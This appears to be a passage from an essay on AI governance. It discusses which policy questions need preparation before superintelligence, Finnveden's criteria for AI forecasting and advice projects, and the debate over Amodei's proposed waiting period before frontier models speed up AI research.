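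Most of these arguments are against binding rules and are much weaker against research. A finance ministry can study a tax on computing power without introducing one. Suppose the study costs $10 million, a good design would save the country $1 billion, and there is only a 5% chance that the ministry will need the design before AI can produce it. The expected saving is $50 million, five times the cost.

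### Questions that can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper partly to answer people who would leave everything except AI safety to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend. They agree that some problems can wait, but argue that others will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government. A superintelligence developed later wouldn't restore democracy, because the same group would control it.

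Other problems arrive late but take years to prepare for. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, and better AI may not speed up the negotiations much. Officials also need time to learn about a subject before they can judge advice on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

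Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning, and without an agreement the winner would take everything. Suppose also that each country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so extra resources matter less to a country the more it already has.

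| | Value of racing for everything | Value of a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| China, with a 20% chance or a 20% share | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| United States, with an 80% chance or an 80% share | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries gain by signing the deal before the race ends. Afterwards the winner can have everything, a payoff of 1, and has no reason to sign. The hard part is making the promise binding, and even then a government that cared mainly about dominating its rival would refuse.

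The same reasoning helps to sort policy questions by whether they can wait.

| Question | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to regulate nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, so a few experts are enough for now |
| How to tax computing power | The tax can, but the research can't | The best design depends on how AI develops, but studies take years |
| Which autonomous weapons to ban | No | Countries are setting the norms now |
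| How to stop a small group seizing power with AI | No | The danger comes before superintelligence, and the group would resist later limits |
| Whether to give AI systems permanent legal rights | The permanent decision can | Better advice may help, but early rules could set a precedent |
| Who may settle other star systems | Only if countries agree to wait | The first to arrive might keep what they take |

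Governments can also prepare without committing to detailed rules. *Radical Optionality* treats AI governance as decision-making under extreme uncertainty. According to Import AI's (2026) summary, it proposes that governments spend heavily on keeping their options open, for example by requiring AI companies to report information and then auditing it. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a similar strategy from the research organisation RAND that includes emergency plans and technology for verifying agreements. Ball could accept much of this, since it requires few guesses about what AI will look like.

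MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that very rapid progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could pass a law now that takes effect only when that sign appears. But AI already writes most of the code at leading companies while people still choose the research, so officials could easily disagree about whether AI was doing half the work.

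### Helping good advice arrive sooner

Differential development means speeding up helpful abilities relative to those that create the problems. Lukas Finnveden has two tests for useful projects. The work should still matter when developers have far more computing power, and it should not duplicate what AI companies will do anyway. A prompt that makes today's model a better forecaster fails the first test if the next model won't need it. Making AI agents generally more capable fails the second.

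A good forecasting benchmark can pass both, because developers may spend years trying to beat it. Keeping accurate dates on newly collected training text can also pass both. Researchers need those dates to train models that know nothing after a certain year, and adding them later may be too hard.

Finnveden would use forecasts about the next year to learn how to make longer-range ones, much as Shulman would test rules of reasoning on questions with known answers. Researchers would keep only lessons that people can understand. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy work badly" might also hold for a question about the next decade, but if a 100,000-word prompt improves one-year forecasts for no known reason, people have no grounds to trust it for longer ones.

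Trust may be easier to build early. Finnveden points out that people are more willing to accept a method before they know what results it will produce, because most expect it to support what they already believe. A government and its opposition might agree today on how to choose and audit an AI adviser on tax. Once the adviser has estimated that one party's tax cut would cost twice what the party claimed, that party has a reason to reject the method.

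One of Finnveden's examples is a non-partisan agency that uses AI to inform government decisions, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. Charles Manski has criticised that office for giving exact figures without a range, so such an agency would need rules about uncertainty as well as neutrality. Finnveden also suggests banning payments for favourable treatment by someone else's AI. Under such a ban, Walmart could run a chatbot that recommends Walmart, but it couldn't pay OpenAI to make ChatGPT do so.

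Several projects from 2025 and 2026 fit Finnveden's description, including ForecastBench, the Zurich models trained only on old text, and Eva Vivalt's test of AI on policy trials. Companies built the systems that do best on ForecastBench, which suggests that ordinary short-term forecasting no longer needs much funding from charities or governments. That money would probably do more for conditional forecasts, long-range questions and tests of policy advice, where AI is weaker and customers are harder to find.

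MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to fix the rules on buying and using AI now, which would be useful even if the transformation is decades away. Better tools won't help officials who can't use them. Ball told Wiblin that young government staff in the United States often use AI through their personal accounts, partly because conversations on official systems may become public records. Agencies that have cut staff may also be unable to move the savings into their technology budgets. Ball found AI useful while drafting the Action Plan. It was very good at listing every legal power the government had on a given issue, though he wouldn't trust it to write a whole statute.

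### Tools that also speed up the dangers

Better reasoning tools may also speed up the development of the AI abilities that cause the problems. If a ministry can use a system to predict which retraining scheme will work, an AI company might use it to predict which experiment will produce a stronger model.

Suppose transformation would come in year eight and reliable advice in year ten. If a project brings advice forward by three years and transformation by one, both arrive in year seven and the gap disappears. If it brings both forward by three years, the gap is still two years and governments have less time to prepare.

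Finnveden accepts this drawback but thinks the benefits outweigh it. Developers can probably build dangerous models by straightforward scaling and tinkering, so better reasoning tools wouldn't make those models arrive much sooner. Many of the worst risks also come from powerful people making mistakes that good advice could prevent. Finnveden prefers projects that get better answers out of existing models, and advises against work on training models with artificial text, because such work would make AI more capable in general.

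The objection has become stronger as AI companies automate their own research, since they can use a new reasoning tool before any ministry does. It applies to some tools more than others. A test that checks whether a model gives conservatives and progressives the same facts would hardly help anyone build a stronger model. A tool that picks promising experiments would help a great deal, so its builders should have a much better reason to think that governments would benefit more than AI companies.

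### Slowing AI down

Delaying the transformation would also allow more time for AI policy advice to become reliable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

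Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

Critics mainly object that the proposed wait is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the wait would gain.

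| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. They say the delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

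For example, if a new model speeds up research 1.5 times as much as the old one, a company that waits 60 days to use it does only as much research in that time as it could have done in 40 days with the new model. The company loses 20 days with each wait, or 120 days over six generations of models. If each new model were three times as useful as the last, the company would lose 40 days with each wait.

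Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain far less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because making superintelligence safe may take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

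Others object to companies choosing the speed of AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. In Congress, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

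A waiting period changes the order only if it slows the transformation more than it slows advice. If advice would otherwise come two years after the transformation, delaying the transformation alone by five months would close about a fifth of the gap. Amodei's version might slow the transformation more than advice, because it restricts only research that makes future models more capable, so a company could let government advisers use the new model during the wait. A stricter design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would let the company use the model only for safety testing, so the advisers might have to wait too.

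Sixty days is long enough to run useful checks on a new AI adviser. Auditors could have the model predict the results of policy trials before they are published, ask it how to regulate its own maker, and test whether its advice changes with the user's politics. They could publish their findings before the model began helping to build its successor. A citizens' assembly that met one weekend a month could meet only two or three times in 60 to 90 days, and no retraining trial would produce results that quickly. Ministries would also need contracts and security approval beforehand, or they could spend the whole period getting permission to use the model.
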